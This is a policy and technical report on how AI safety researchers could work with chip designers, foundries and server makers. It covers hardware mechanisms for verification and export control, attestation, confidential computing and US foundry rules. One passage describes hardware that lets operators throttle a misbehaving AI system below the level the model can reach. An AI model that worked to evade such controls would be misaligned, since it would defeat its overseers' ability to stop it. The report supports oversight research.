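# Collaboration between AI safety researchers and chip designers and foundries

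## AI chips, who makes them, and what safety researchers want from them

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. A few companies design the most capable ones, and even fewer manufacture them. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have proposed chip features that would let an outsider confirm where a chip is or what it is computing, or would limit what its owner can do with it. Researchers can outline these features and sometimes demonstrate them, but putting them into the most capable chips usually requires help from the companies that control the design, manufacturing and firmware, which is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip.

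### From architecture to data centre

A chip begins with a chip designer, the company that decides what the chip does and owns the design. Its architects decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how fast it can fetch data from memory, and how it will exchange data with neighbouring chips. They also plan the chip's security at this stage, because a protected area for secret keys needs its own circuits. Engineers then describe the design in a specialised programming language, simulate it to find errors, and turn it into a physical layout of transistors and wires.

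The designer sends the finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The industry calls this handover tape-out. A change before tape-out takes engineering time, but correcting the hardware afterward can require new production masks and another manufacturing run, and delay the chip by months.

The foundry prints the layout onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. For the most advanced chips, it depends on a type of lithography machine that only the Dutch firm ASML makes (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). After testing, the foundry or a specialist packaging company mounts the processor in a single package with stacks of fast memory from a memory manufacturer.

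Server manufacturers then build the chips into servers. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* names Dell and Supermicro as two that do this with Nvidia's chips. A cloud provider or an AI company installs the servers in a data centre and wires them together. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling. Most AI developers rent chips from cloud providers and use them over a network, so a company may not own the chips it trains its models on. The chip's designer keeps some influence after the sale because it can issue new firmware for chips already in use.

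### Why researchers look to hardware

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are published, anyone can copy and share them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues cite the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A finished model is a file, so a thief can also copy it and run it elsewhere. Chips are physical goods, so while one customer uses a chip's computing power, nobody else can, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect an unwelcome user.

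Chips are also easy to count, and large numbers of them are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. They come from only a few suppliers. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the United States and its allies have a competitive advantage at nearly every step of advanced chip production. A handful of governments and firms could therefore, in principle, put a feature into almost every leading AI chip. Requiring that feature would leave most other chip production unaffected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

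The argument has limits, most of which its proponents concede. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips, Sastry and colleagues estimate, and some specialised models with dangerous uses need little computing power to train or run. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, so a threshold that catches every worrying project one year will miss some later. Hardware offers the most control over very large training runs and large-scale services, and very little over a small group running a stolen model.

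### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

Researchers propose "hardware-enabled mechanisms", their term for any features in or beside an AI chip that verify or enforce rules about the chip's location or use. O'Gara and colleagues count network cards and switches as relevant hardware. They also include mechanisms that need only a firmware or driver update to put an existing security function to a new use.

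The US government asked for ideas of this kind before the term caught on. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, tightened its rules on AI chips. It also invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models with worrying capabilities. Chips with such hardware might be exempt from some of the controls.

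*Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, gave the fullest early account of what safety researchers want from AI chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, released it in January 2024 in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank. The report introduced the concept of "on-chip governance mechanisms", meaning secure physical mechanisms in chips or associated hardware that could carry out policies (CNAS, 2024). It describes two main functions for them. With verification, a chip's user makes a claim about a computation, such as its size, and another party can check the claim without seeing the user's code or data. With an operating licence, the chip works only while it holds a valid key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

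The report's case rests largely on similar technology already being in commercial use. iPhones use security hardware to block unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But CNAS acknowledged that commercial versions do not usually defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It proposed starting with firmware updates on exported chips, then moving to chips on which tampering leaves visible traces, and finally to chips that resist tampering. CNAS estimated that the technical work would take between 18 months and four years. It expected chip firms to do the large majority of that work, which is the main reason collaboration with industry became a question.

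More detailed designs followed within months. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) described a minimal operating licence that a firmware update could deliver. In August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposed FlexHEG, a secure add-on to AI chips that could apply changing rules. The same month, specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy met at a workshop, and O'Gara and colleagues later wrote up its open questions. By December, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) was using "hardware-enabled mechanisms" as a term for all such designs.

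The number of proposed hardware mechanisms has kept growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists 20 and sorts them by whether they monitor computing, verify claims about it or enforce limits on it. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), recent feasibility surveys found that the enforcement mechanisms in particular were still mostly policy proposals, far from designs that engineers could build.

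### Four purposes

The proposals serve four different ends, and the same circuit can serve more than one.

The most immediate goal is enforcing export rules. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it has had no reliable way to know who holds a chip after export. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Location verification is meant to catch this by having a server at a known place send a signal to the chip and time the reply. The delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

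A second purpose is protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which make up most of its value. Someone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips in a cluster, which would make it harder to intercept weights or training data. The AI developers who rent or buy the chips want this protection for their own reasons.

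Third, hardware could help verify promises about AI development. If two governments agreed to train no model above a certain size, neither would take the other's word or give the other's inspectors unlimited access to its data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, outlines a scheme in which both sides install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build a shared one that each has checked, where sensitive computations can run in private. According to the report, this sort of verification could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

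The last purpose is to stop an AI system that misbehaves. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* proposes a chip that normally runs at full speed but that an operator can slow down, using controls at a lower level than the model can reach.

These purposes require different levels of security because the opponent differs. A smuggler, or a government cheating on a treaty, has the chip in its own building and has time to take it apart. A developer guarding its weights usually wants the protection to work and will help maintain it, and the operator of a misbehaving model is also on the chip designer's side. A feature that is good enough for a cooperative owner may be useless against a hostile one, so a claim that a mechanism works means little unless the opponent is specified.

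### Degrees of collaboration

"Collaboration" between researchers and a chip company can mean anything from a conversation to a redesigned processor. We can divide it into five degrees, ordered by how much each requires of the company.

Exchanging information requires the least of a chip company. It might explain what its security features can do, or comment on a proposal before publication. CNAS wanted a standing technical panel for this, with members from industry and academia who would advise a government working group on chip security.

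Testing a product is a bigger request, since the results may embarrass the manufacturer. Researchers can buy a chip and attack it without permission, but if the manufacturer helps, they get documentation and the flaws they find are more likely to be fixed. CNAS suggested a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of current AI chips.

A prototype on existing chips shows that an idea can work before anyone commits to manufacturing it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in September 2025 that location checks had been successfully demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. The demonstration used attestation, a function the chips already had, in which a chip sends a signed message that proves its identity. A prototype like this may need little or no involvement from the chip's designer, so its existence is weak evidence of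 a partnership.

Changing a chip's firmware is hard without the maker's consent, because a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that its maker has signed. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* estimated that a firmware update could add a basic operating licence to existing chips within a year, if they had certain fairly common security features. Chips already sold could also receive the update.

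Changes to the silicon are the most demanding. The CNAS report centres on a hardened security module that would block a chip from operating without valid firmware and, where required, a licence. Designers must include the module before tape-out, so chips already in data centres would not have it.

Chip companies also build features on their own, either because customers want secure products or because the law requires them. These features can match ones that safety researchers have proposed even when no researcher was involved, so they should not be confused with the work described above.

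In late 2024 CNAS was urging policymakers to pursue location checks based on timed signals. A year later Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* carried a Reuters report that Nvidia had built similar optional software, which would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The company described it as a way for data centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. In May 2026 Nvidia introduced the product, Fleet Intelligence, to developers, again as a monitoring service, with a check on the integrity of each chip.

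Legal pressure was building over the same period. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on covered chips before export, starting within 180 days of enactment, according to the bill text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. On 30 November 2026, a day before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress about diverted chips, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory outside the United States for neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, and Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export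 controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company as saying that customers could use it to verify identity and location "for BIS audits".

That same week, congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, but it had not yet become law. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

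An optional monitoring product became a compliance tool in about a year. Researchers may well have influenced this change, since their proposals were public and lawmakers had taken up the idea. But customer demand and the threat of legislation are enough to explain what Nvidia did. Calling it collaboration would require more direct evidence, such as a joint test, shared design documents or an outside researcher with a say in the specification.

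## Which companies can change what in a chip

The designer controls most of a chip's specification and usually also holds the secret key that signs the firmware. An outside researcher who wants a say in that part of the specification has to get it from the designer. Other companies control less. A foundry knows how many chips it has made, a server manufacturer decides what surrounds them, and a data centre's operator decides who has physical access to them.

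Cloud companies that design their own chips can change the most without another company's consent, because they control the chip, its firmware and the building it runs in. Nvidia and others that design chips for sale rank second. AI laboratories that have recently started designing chips rank third, since they still depend on partners. Design contractors, licensors and foundries can change the least because they mostly work to somebody else's specification.

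The value of a feature also depends on how many chips it reaches, and Nvidia ranks first by that measure. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia still dominated the market for AI chips. Its exact share depends on whether one counts sales, which exclude chips such as those Google makes for its own data centres, or installed computing power, which includes them. In manufacturing, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at over 90 percent as of 2023. That figure is three years old and not specific to AI chips, but it explains why so many proposals involve the Taiwanese company.

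### Cloud companies that design their own chips

Google designs its tensor processing units (TPUs) and runs them in its own data centres. The line includes chips for training models and for inference, or running finished models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Google already tracks its own chips, and it could plan a security feature for a new TPU, write the firmware, install the chip in its own servers and let an inspector see it without asking a customer. Amazon has similar control over its Trainium chips, and Microsoft over its Maia chips.

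Meta designs chips mainly for its own services. The Free Press Journal mentioned reports that Meta planned to put its next generation of chips into production in September 2026. A request for new hardware would therefore have to wait for the generation after that.

These companies also buy many Nvidia processors, and for those they are ordinary customers. They can lock the server room and decide when to install new firmware, but they cannot sign their own firmware.

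A feature in a chip that never leaves its owner's building does little against smuggling. It could do more to protect model weights or verify a promise about AI development. Verification creates a conflict of interest, though, because if Google designs the hardware that reports on Google's own training runs, outsiders have to trust the company being inspected. Independent testing would matter more for such a chip than for one whose designer and user are different companies.

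### Nvidia, AMD and Intel

Nvidia controls the circuits and firmware of the processors that most AI developers depend on. It also designs networking equipment and complete racks, so it could change how chips communicate as well as what each one does. After a sale, the customer controls the building where the chips are housed and can delay updates. Nvidia can still impose requirements through its terms of business, as it did when it made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some foreign customers.

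AMD has the same kind of control over its Instinct processors. In an August interview with Axios, OpenAI's hardware chief named both AMD and Nvidia as suppliers that OpenAI would need. Buyers who disliked a feature in Nvidia's chips could therefore buy AMD's instead, unless both companies adopted the feature.

Intel both designs chips and runs a foundry, so in principle it could take a security feature from initial design to packaged chip on its own. However, it had TSMC manufacture its Gaudi AI processors. Intel may have more to offer through its CPUs, the general-purpose processors that start a server and send work to the AI chips. A CPU can check the server's software before any model runs.

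### AI laboratories that have become designers

Several companies worked on OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, unveiled in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and the chip company Broadcom contributed specific expertise. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) credits Broadcom with implementing the design in silicon and supplying the networking, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, with board and rack expertise. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process.

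OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. Anyone who wanted a protected circuit in the chip had to ask within those nine months. The announcement covers speed, energy use and cost, but doesn't mention security hardware. By August the company was well into developing a second chip and had begun planning a third. Researchers probably have a better chance of influencing the third, since its engineers have settled less of the design.

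Jalapeño is for inference only. OpenAI still trains its models on chips from Nvidia and others, so a feature in Jalapeño could not show how large a model OpenAI had trained. It could report on how OpenAI runs its models for customers. Even there OpenAI would share control, because Microsoft is expected to buy 40 percent of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference*. A data centre owner could object to the reports even if OpenAI were willing to send them.

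Anthropic is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 it confirmed that it was hiring a team to design chips for its Claude models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers*. The company gave no timeline, did not say whether it would manufacture the chips itself, and said it would keep using hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The Free Press Journal also mentions reported talks with Samsung about manufacturing, and says the French company Mistral is considering a chip of its own.

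A new chip team is easier to influence than one with a design close to tape-out. OpenAI and Anthropic also employ safety researchers, who can start discussing security hardware with their chip designers without an agreement between companies. Both laboratories would have the same conflict of interest as Google, because each would be designing hardware to report on its own conduct.

### Design partners, Arm and start-ups

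Broadcom's role in Jalapeño is typical of a design partner. The customer decides what the chip should do, and the partner turns that into a layout a foundry can manufacture, often adding circuits it has already tested. Marvell does similar work for cloud companies. Neither can add a key store against a customer's wishes, but a partner that developed a good one could offer it to each new customer, and it might end up in several companies' chips. Google has long used Broadcom for its TPUs, so Broadcom alone could offer a ready-made security block to two of the designers discussed here.

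Arm, a British company, licenses processor designs and the instruction set that software uses to control them. Its technology is common in CPUs and in the small control processors inside larger chips. The company that designs an AI chip usually also designs the arithmetic units that do most of the chip's work, so Arm has little influence over them. Arm could publish a design for a secure control processor, but it would have no effect until a licensee built it into a product.

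Smaller designers such as Cerebras, which makes processors almost as large as a whole silicon wafer, own their designs just as Nvidia does. A start-up with few customers has fewer old products to support, so it may find it easier to try an unusual security feature. Its chips would make up a small part of the world's computing power, so the feature would mainly serve as a demonstration for larger companies.

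### Huawei and other Chinese designers

Huawei controls the design and firmware of its Ascend processors and could in principle change as much in them as Nvidia can in its own. Other Chinese designers include Biren, Moore Threads and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, checks that covered only American chips would leave out a growing share of China's computing power.

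Joint engineering with Huawei is hard to imagine at present, because the company has been under strict US export restrictions since 2020. Published designs that each side can examine are more realistic. Export controls also limit how many chips a requirement on TSMC could reach. As Chinese designers lose access to TSMC, they will get more of their chips from foundries in China.

### What foundries can and cannot do

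A foundry can use the finished layout to work out a chip's size and roughly how many transistors it has. It does not choose what the circuits do, and it could not add a protected key store without the designer's engineers. This applies to TSMC, Samsung and Intel's foundry business when they manufacture for other companies. Samsung also makes the fast memory that AI chips need.

Foundries can help give each chip an identity. During testing, a machine can write a unique secret key into memory that can be written only once, or instruct the chip to generate a key internally. The foundry or designer then records a matching public key, which lets others verify the chip's signature later. The designer must first include the memory in the layout and write the procedure. If the key comes from outside the chip, whoever handles it could copy it, so the factory step needs protection.

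Packaging makes chips harder to count. Nvidia was among the companies that wanted to send TSMC a blueprint and get back a product ready to ship, as Shilov reported in *TSMC* (2023), and TSMC both manufactured and packaged Nvidia's H100. But TSMC was short of packaging capacity and had certified two outside companies for final assembly. When an outside company does the packaging, the foundry ships bare dies, the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. The foundry knows how many dies it shipped, but not how many became working processors or where those processors went.

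### How Huawei allegedly obtained chips from TSMC

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key die inside two Huawei processors, the Ascend 910B and 910C, despite US restrictions. The House Select Committee on China (2026) alleged in an August letter to the Commerce Department that Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as though for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. According to the letter, TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty and has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

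The evidence that TSMC made the dies is stronger than the evidence for how many it made, because TechInsights traced the die to TSMC, while the volume is an outside estimate. The committee, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, refers to millions of dies. CSIS refers to more than two million chips, allegedly bought through front companies. Both may be counting the same dies. If so, Huawei could have built fewer than two million complete processors from them, since a 910C combines two dies.

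The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control chips by counting them at the factory. TSMC presumably knew how many wafers it had made for Sophgo. According to the committee, it didn't know who the real customer was, and a more exact count would not have helped it find out.

### The rules for foundries since November 2026

The US government responded in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The committee argues in its letter that, before then, a front company could simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user. The new rule shifted the burden of proof by requiring foundries and outside packagers to presume that any logic chip made on a 14- or 16-nanometre or more advanced process was a restricted AI chip, and that exporting it anywhere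 required a licence.

Exceptions depended largely on who had designed or packaged the chip. An "approved" designer has passed a US government review. "Authorized" is a provisional status for companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries that agree to provide information, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*. It also says foundries must vet customers with a form on which any unresolved "yes" counts as a warning sign. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* adds that the rules required quarterly reporting for authorized designers. At the same time, BIS added 16 companies to its trade blacklist, partly because of the risk that they would divert chips to Huawei, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*.

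In May 2025, BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the broader Biden-era framework in which the foundry rule's worldwide licence requirement had first appeared. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, warned that foundries might conclude that the licence requirement had lapsed too. He said that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries were still following the foundry rule.

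The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with the ambiguity on 19 November 2026. In a notice on its page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, BIS presents the new rule mainly as a control on remote access to AI chips and says the rule formally ends the Diffusion Rule. For foundries, the main change is a separate licence requirement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that foundries and packagers now need a licence to transfer the covered chips for any designer that is neither approved nor authorized, whatever the destination.

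The rule also narrows the exceptions to the licence requirement. Previously, some foundries and approved packagers could avoid needing a licence by attesting to the characteristics of the finished chip. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS has restricted this exception for designers that are located, or have a parent company based, in China or a range of other countries. Foundries should check the designer's location and its parent's headquarters separately. This identifies a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary if its ownership is disclosed, but may miss a front company that hides its owner.

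Designers outside China are also affected. Holland & Knight notes that companies based in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave eligible companies until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

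Foundries reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that TSMC would halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers obtained US licences. That would leave Chinese designers mostly with older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Samsung also suspended some deliveries, according to a Financial Times report cited in Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026). The pause affected smartphone chips too, although the newspaper expected the US government to license those.

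Foundries have a strong legal reason to find out who designed an advanced chip and who owns the designer. They could use the same records to note which chips have a particular security feature. The rules don't give them a say in what the chip computes.

### Four requests

A **firmware update** needs the agreement of whoever holds the chip's firmware-signing key, and it can use only the circuits the chip already has. If researchers wanted Nvidia's processors to sign a new kind of report about the software they are running, Nvidia could write and release the update without asking its foundry or its customers. Those customers could keep the old firmware unless a contract, a law or the chip itself prevented them. Google could write and release such an update for its TPUs and also install it throughout its data centres. For Jalapeño, either OpenAI or Broadcom would have to agree, depending on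 which of them holds the key.

A new protected key store needs new circuits, so the designer must agree to it before tape-out. CSIS estimates that major design and manufacturing changes typically take two to three years. A design partner may have to fit the store into the layout, and the foundry has to offer a suitable kind of memory and help load the keys. Intel comes closest to doing all this alone, provided it uses its own factories. Nvidia can decide alone to add the store but needs TSMC to carry it out.

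Designers can build on Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed. A root of trust is a small protected part of a chip that holds keys and checks firmware before it runs. A server manufacturer could also put a separate security chip on the circuit board without the AI chip designer's help. This would be a weaker substitute, because an attacker with access to the board could try to interfere with the connection between the two chips.

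**A tamper-evident enclosure** depends less on the chip's designer. Dell or Supermicro could put seals and sensors around a server they already build, and a cloud company could do the same in its own data centre. Researchers could buy a server and build a prototype without anyone's permission, though they would have to work out how to cool the enclosed server and might lose the warranty. The chip's designer has to take part if opening the enclosure should make the chip erase its keys, because the chip needs a way to receive the signal. The data centre's operator must also agree, because inspectors need to get in to check the seals.

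**A count of chips produced.** A foundry could count the dies it makes without another company's help. TSMC could also count finished processors where it does the packaging. Releasing the numbers is harder, because order volumes are commercially sensitive and the foundry would probably need its customer's consent or a government order. A designer could publish its own sales figures, but an outsider could not check them. The most reliable count would come from comparing the records of the foundry, the packager and the designer, and looking for chips that appear in one set but not the next.

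The US government already collects some of the data for such a count. Under the November rule, US-headquartered companies can avoid a new licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil if the required monthly reports are filed. According to National Law Review, the reports must include the product, its computing performance, the quantity, the parties and the destination. They cover shipments rather than production, and only part of the trade, but they show that a government can obtain this kind of information without changing a chip.

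The ranking therefore works well for firmware and key stores, which require the designer's consent, but poorly for enclosures and chip counts, which server manufacturers and foundries could begin without a designer's engineers. Researchers who cannot get a meeting at Nvidia could approach those companies instead.

### Possible partners compared

The last column is a judgement about where each company could most plausibly begin. It does not describe planned projects.

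| Company | What it can change | Relevant features or projects | Most plausible first joint project (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU circuits, firmware, servers and data centres | TPUs; Caliptra; tracking of its own chips | Outside testing of a tamper-evident TPU server |
| Amazon | Trainium circuits, firmware, servers and data centres | Trainium; Nitro, its security hardware for servers | A test of signed reports from Trainium servers |
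| Microsoft | Maia circuits, firmware, servers and data centres | Maia; Caliptra; expected purchases of Jalapeño | A public security review of Caliptra in an AI chip |
| Meta | Circuits and firmware of its own chips, and its data centres | Next-generation AI chip | A security review before the following tape-out |
| Nvidia | Circuits, firmware, networking and racks for the largest group of buyers | Fleet Intelligence; attestation; Caliptra | Independent testing of the firmware behind its chips' signed reports |
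| AMD | Circuits and firmware of its AI chips and CPUs | Instinct; Caliptra | A prototype signed report on existing Instinct chips |
| Intel | Circuits and firmware, plus manufacturing in its own factories | Gaudi; server CPUs; foundry business | A prototype in which an Intel CPU checks an AI server's software |
| OpenAI | The design of Jalapeño and its successors, with Broadcom | Jalapeño; second and third generations | Security requirements for the third-generation chip |
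| Anthropic | The design of a future chip | In-house chip team | Security requirements written before the architecture is settled |
| Broadcom and Marvell | How a customer's design becomes a layout; reusable circuits | Jalapeño and TPUs (Broadcom); custom chips for cloud companies (Marvell) | A reusable key store that several customers could adopt |
| Arm | Licensed CPUs and control processors | Processor designs and security specifications | A reference design for a secure control processor |
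| Cerebras and other start-ups | Circuits and firmware, in small numbers of chips | Wafer-sized processors (Cerebras) | A small production run with an experimental security feature |
| Huawei | Ascend circuits and firmware | Ascend 910B and 910C | Comments on openly published verification designs, through academic intermediaries |
| TSMC | Manufacturing records, customer checks and the loading of keys | US due-diligence rules; in-house packaging | A trial count of one consenting designer's chips |
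| Samsung | The same as TSMC, plus memory | Foundry and memory businesses | A trial of secure key loading with a smaller designer |
| Dell and Supermicro | Server boards, cases and seals | Servers built around Nvidia chips | A tamper-evident case for an existing server |

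## Security features that AI chips already have

Anyone relying on a report from an AI chip needs to know that it came from a real chip running its maker's firmware. Nvidia's data-centre chips can already prove this remotely, through attestation. They can also run a model without letting the data centre's operator read it. Nvidia built both features for its customers, but many of the mechanisms that safety researchers have proposed would depend on them.

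### How a chip proves what it is

Nvidia has published only an outline of how attestation works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues filled in much of the detail for the H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver software and comparing them with Nvidia's patents.

The process starts with a unique secret key that each chip receives during manufacture. The H100 stores this key in fuses that nobody can change. Nvidia issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

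Each time the chip starts, it first runs code stored in permanent memory, which no update can alter. This code checks that Nvidia signed the next piece of firmware before running it, and that firmware checks the piece after it. This chain of checks is called secure boot. The chip also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. It combines some of these measurements with its factory secret to create another key, the attestation key, so different firmware leads to a different key.

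Anyone who wants proof runs a program called a verifier, and the exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. Nobody could have predicted it, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
2. The chip returns a report of its measurements, tied to the random number and signed with the attestation key. An H100 report has 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the chip's firmware and driver.
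3. The verifier traces the attestation key back to Nvidia through a chain of five certificates. It uses its own copy of the last one, Nvidia's root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the copy on the server. It also asks an Nvidia online service whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The verifier checks the signature on the report.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for those versions of the firmware and driver. If any value differs, the chip fails.

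Passing an attestation check shows that a genuine Nvidia chip replied after the verifier sent its number, and that Nvidia had approved the measured firmware and settings. It doesn't show where the chip is, who owns it or what it is computing, so a smuggled H100 would pass. Delay-based location checks try to work out where the chip is by timing its reply.

The chip's report doesn't identify the model either. On a server set up for confidential computing, the CPU signs a separate report on the software present at launch (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). To find out which training program was running, a verifier would need both reports and would need to have examined the program beforehand.

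A match is also only as informative as the reference values. Measuring everything in a chip's memory would be impractical, so Nvidia measures only some of the chip's settings. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a programmer who had worked out the steps of attestation still had to ask what some of the measurements covered. A chip running approved firmware will also pass even if that firmware has a flaw.

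### Keeping the operator out

Data centres can encrypt data on disks and networks, but they normally have to decrypt it for processing, and whoever controls the server can then read it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during processing too.

To protect users' data, Nvidia's AI chips need a CPU with security technology from Intel (TDX) or AMD (SEV), according to the company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The CPU runs a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment whose memory the operator's own software cannot read. Nvidia's driver runs inside it and sets up a shared secret key with the AI chip. After the chip passes attestation, the user can start work. The driver and the chip then encrypt the data they exchange and attach a code that exposes any alteration. They also count their messages, so an attacker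 cannot record one and resend it.

Data inside the AI chip is unencrypted because the chip has to compute with it. A firewall blocks the operator from accessing the chip's memory and most of its control registers, which hold settings and status. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about four million register addresses from the operator's side. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02 percent, or 1,042 fields, in confidential mode. The researchers could not tell what most of these fields reveal because Nvidia does not publish the specifications.

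The operator can still see that the chip is present and whether it is healthy. Gu and colleagues found that the operator could also follow some of the traffic between the driver and the chip. The contents of commands were encrypted, but most of the information about their order and status was not, and the operator could get a hint of a transfer's size from how long it took. The operator can also cut the power at any time, and Nvidia does not promise to prevent that or to stop a sophisticated physical attack on the chip.

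Confidential mode also limits what inspectors can see. It turns off the chip's performance counters, which record how its parts are behaving, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. An inspector might want the counters for the same reason. A development mode turns them back on, and the attestation report shows when that mode is active, but a company guarding its model would not want to use it. An inspector would probably have to rely on software inside the protected environment to report on the work, and the user would have to agree to run that software.

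### From Hopper to Blackwell

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A Hopper chip working alone encrypts the programs and data it exchanges with the CPU. Large models often need several chips, which exchange data over fast links called NVLink. Hopper has a mode that puts eight chips in one confidential virtual machine, but it leaves the traffic between them unencrypted to improve performance. Attestation in this mode covers both the chips and the switches that connect them.

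Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic between up to eight chips. It also supports a more direct encrypted route between the CPU and the AI chip. On Hopper, the driver has to copy encrypted data into a shared area of memory before the chip can read it. The direct route avoids this step, but the CPU and the AI chip must both support it, and it was not yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026.

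NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the newer Rubin generation as the third to support confidential computing. Attestation is also spreading to other equipment, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several network cards and the latest NVLink switch. This could matter for verifying large training runs, because an inspector would want to know how the chips connect as well as what each one is running.

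### What confidential mode costs

A chip in confidential mode does arithmetic about as fast as usual. The delays come from moving data and instructions over encrypted links, so the slowdown depends on the workload. NVIDIA claims 98 percent of unprotected performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, published in July 2026.

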